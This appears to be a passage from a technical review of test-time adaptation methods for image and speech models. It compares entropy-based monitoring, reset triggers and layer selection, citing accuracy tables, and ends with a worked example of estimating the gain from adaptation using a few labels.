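Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a monitor to control the size of the updates. Their method, POEM, first records the entropies of the source model's predictions on held-out inputs from the original conditions. It converts each new entropy into its rank u among these, from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, u averages 0.5. The method then places imaginary bets that u will be higher or lower, starting with a wealth S of 1:

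S_new = S_old × (1 + ε(u − 0.5))

The number ε sets the direction and size of the bet, and the method chooses ε from earlier inputs. With ε = 1 and u = 0.8 for every input, wealth passes 100 after 18 inputs. If the entropies had not changed, the probability of ever reaching 100 would be at most 1%.

POEM uses the same bets to set a target entropy for each input, and updates the model to move its entropy towards that target instead of towards zero. With no shift, ε stays near zero and the updates are tiny. On clean ImageNet images, all the methods tested kept their accuracy, but POEM barely changed calibration while the others tended to worsen it. Under the most severe corruptions, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 62.2% for Tent.

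POEM tests for a change in entropy, which need not mean a change in accuracy. Bar and colleagues assume that P(y|x) stays fixed, and acknowledge that label shift alone could trigger unnecessary updates. Unknown classes probably could too, because they raise entropy and the model has no correct label to move towards.

### Resets that depend on the model's predictions

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* proposes resetting a model only when its predictions begin to concentrate on a few classes. To detect this, the method averages the class scores over a batch, converts the average to probabilities, and compares their entropy with its running average. If the entropy is unusually low, the method resets layers starting with those nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the entropy is further below normal.

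The table shows accuracy for ROID, an adaptation method with its own safeguards, used alone and with two kinds of reset. The blended corruptions are the hardest version of the long stream built to test RDumb. The other two streams repeat four conditions 20 times.

| Stream | Source model | ROID | Reset every 1,000 batches | Reset on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended corruptions, hardest version | 1.3% | 12.5% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
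| Four severe corruptions, repeated | 3.1% | 38.0% | 37.2% | 41.6% |
| Four visual styles, repeated | 32.5% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 46.5% |

Resets made almost no difference under the style changes, perhaps because ROID was already stable there. ETA, which has no protection against collapse, declined under the same changes, from 41.2% on the first pass to 34.2% on the twentieth.

Predictions can also become concentrated without any collapse, as in a run of photographs from a hammer shop. The running average adjusts if the imbalance lasts, and an experiment on corrupted images suggests that mistaken resets do little harm, since lowering the threshold to allow more of them improved accuracy. Failing to reset a model that needs it is more serious. A model that mistakes mugs for flasks and flasks for mugs still predicts both classes at normal rates, so this signal would never trigger a reset.

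### Choosing layers by the kind of shift

Knowing the kind of shift can help in choosing which layers to update. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one part of a network at a time with a small set of labelled examples. Updating the first layers worked best for corrupted images. Updating the middle layers worked best when the classes contained new subtypes, such as different vegetables, which is a semantic shift in the sense used here. Updating the last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels changed. *GeneralizeFormer* (2025), which generates new parameters for each test distribution, showed a similar pattern.

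Lee and colleagues also tested adaptation without labels, using MEMO without resets. On ImageNet-C, updating all the layers cut accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. These tests covered only corruptions, so they don't show that middle layers are the right ones to update for drawings when there are no labels.

Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024), in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, found that the best layers to adapt depended on the loss as well as the shift. Their method, GALA, chooses layers for each input without being given the type of shift. It compares the direction of each layer's proposed update with that of the layer's previous updates, and skips the update if the directions differ too much. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy when it learns from its own predicted labels.

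| Test set | What changes | Source model | All layers | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Visual style | 81.0% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 75.1% | 65.7% | 75.5% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 40.8% | 35.4% | 44.2% |

GALA avoided the losses from updating every layer, but updates can be consistent and still wrong. If the model labels every drawing of a mug "flask", the updates may all point in the same direction, and the filter would accept them.

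Choosing layers is harder when one batch contains several kinds of shift. *MoETTA* (2025) attributes existing methods' failure on mixed streams to conflicting updates, because foggy and noisy images need different corrections. It gives the model several sets of adjustable parameters and chooses among them for each image. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) adapts the normalisation statistics instead, and reports about 5% better accuracy than DeYO on mixed-corruption batches. Both approaches could go wrong if they end up grouping images by class, since a group containing only hammers brings back the label-shift problem.

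Checks and per-image choices also take time. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested adaptation methods on ImageNet-C under time limits. The method that usually won without limits lost in 211 of 240 tests. If a slow method handles only half of the incoming batches, it breaks even with the source model only if it is twice as accurate on the batches it handles.

### Confident errors and a few labels

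The signals above would probably all miss the errors for the speaker who pronounces "caught" like "cot", even though the recogniser gets every "caught" wrong. The vowel is common in the training recordings, so the recogniser's entropy is normal, and neither POEM's bets nor the uncertainty alarm would respond. The answer "cot" wouldn't flip during adaptation. Several recognisers trained on the same recordings would agree on it, and one extra "cot" would hardly concentrate the predictions. An accent with vowels unlike any in training is easier to detect because it is more likely to raise entropy. None of these studies tested its signal on speech, so these predictions are inferred from how the signals work.

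A small number of labels can settle what the signals can't. The two shops differ only on inputs where the source and adapted models disagree, so those are the only ones that need labels. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of inputs, and someone labels 50 of these at random. If the adapted model is right on 30, the source model on 10 and neither on the other 10, the estimated gain is

0.20 × (30 − 10)/50 = 8 points

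with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 12 points. The operator has to keep a copy of the source model running and repeat the check when conditions change.
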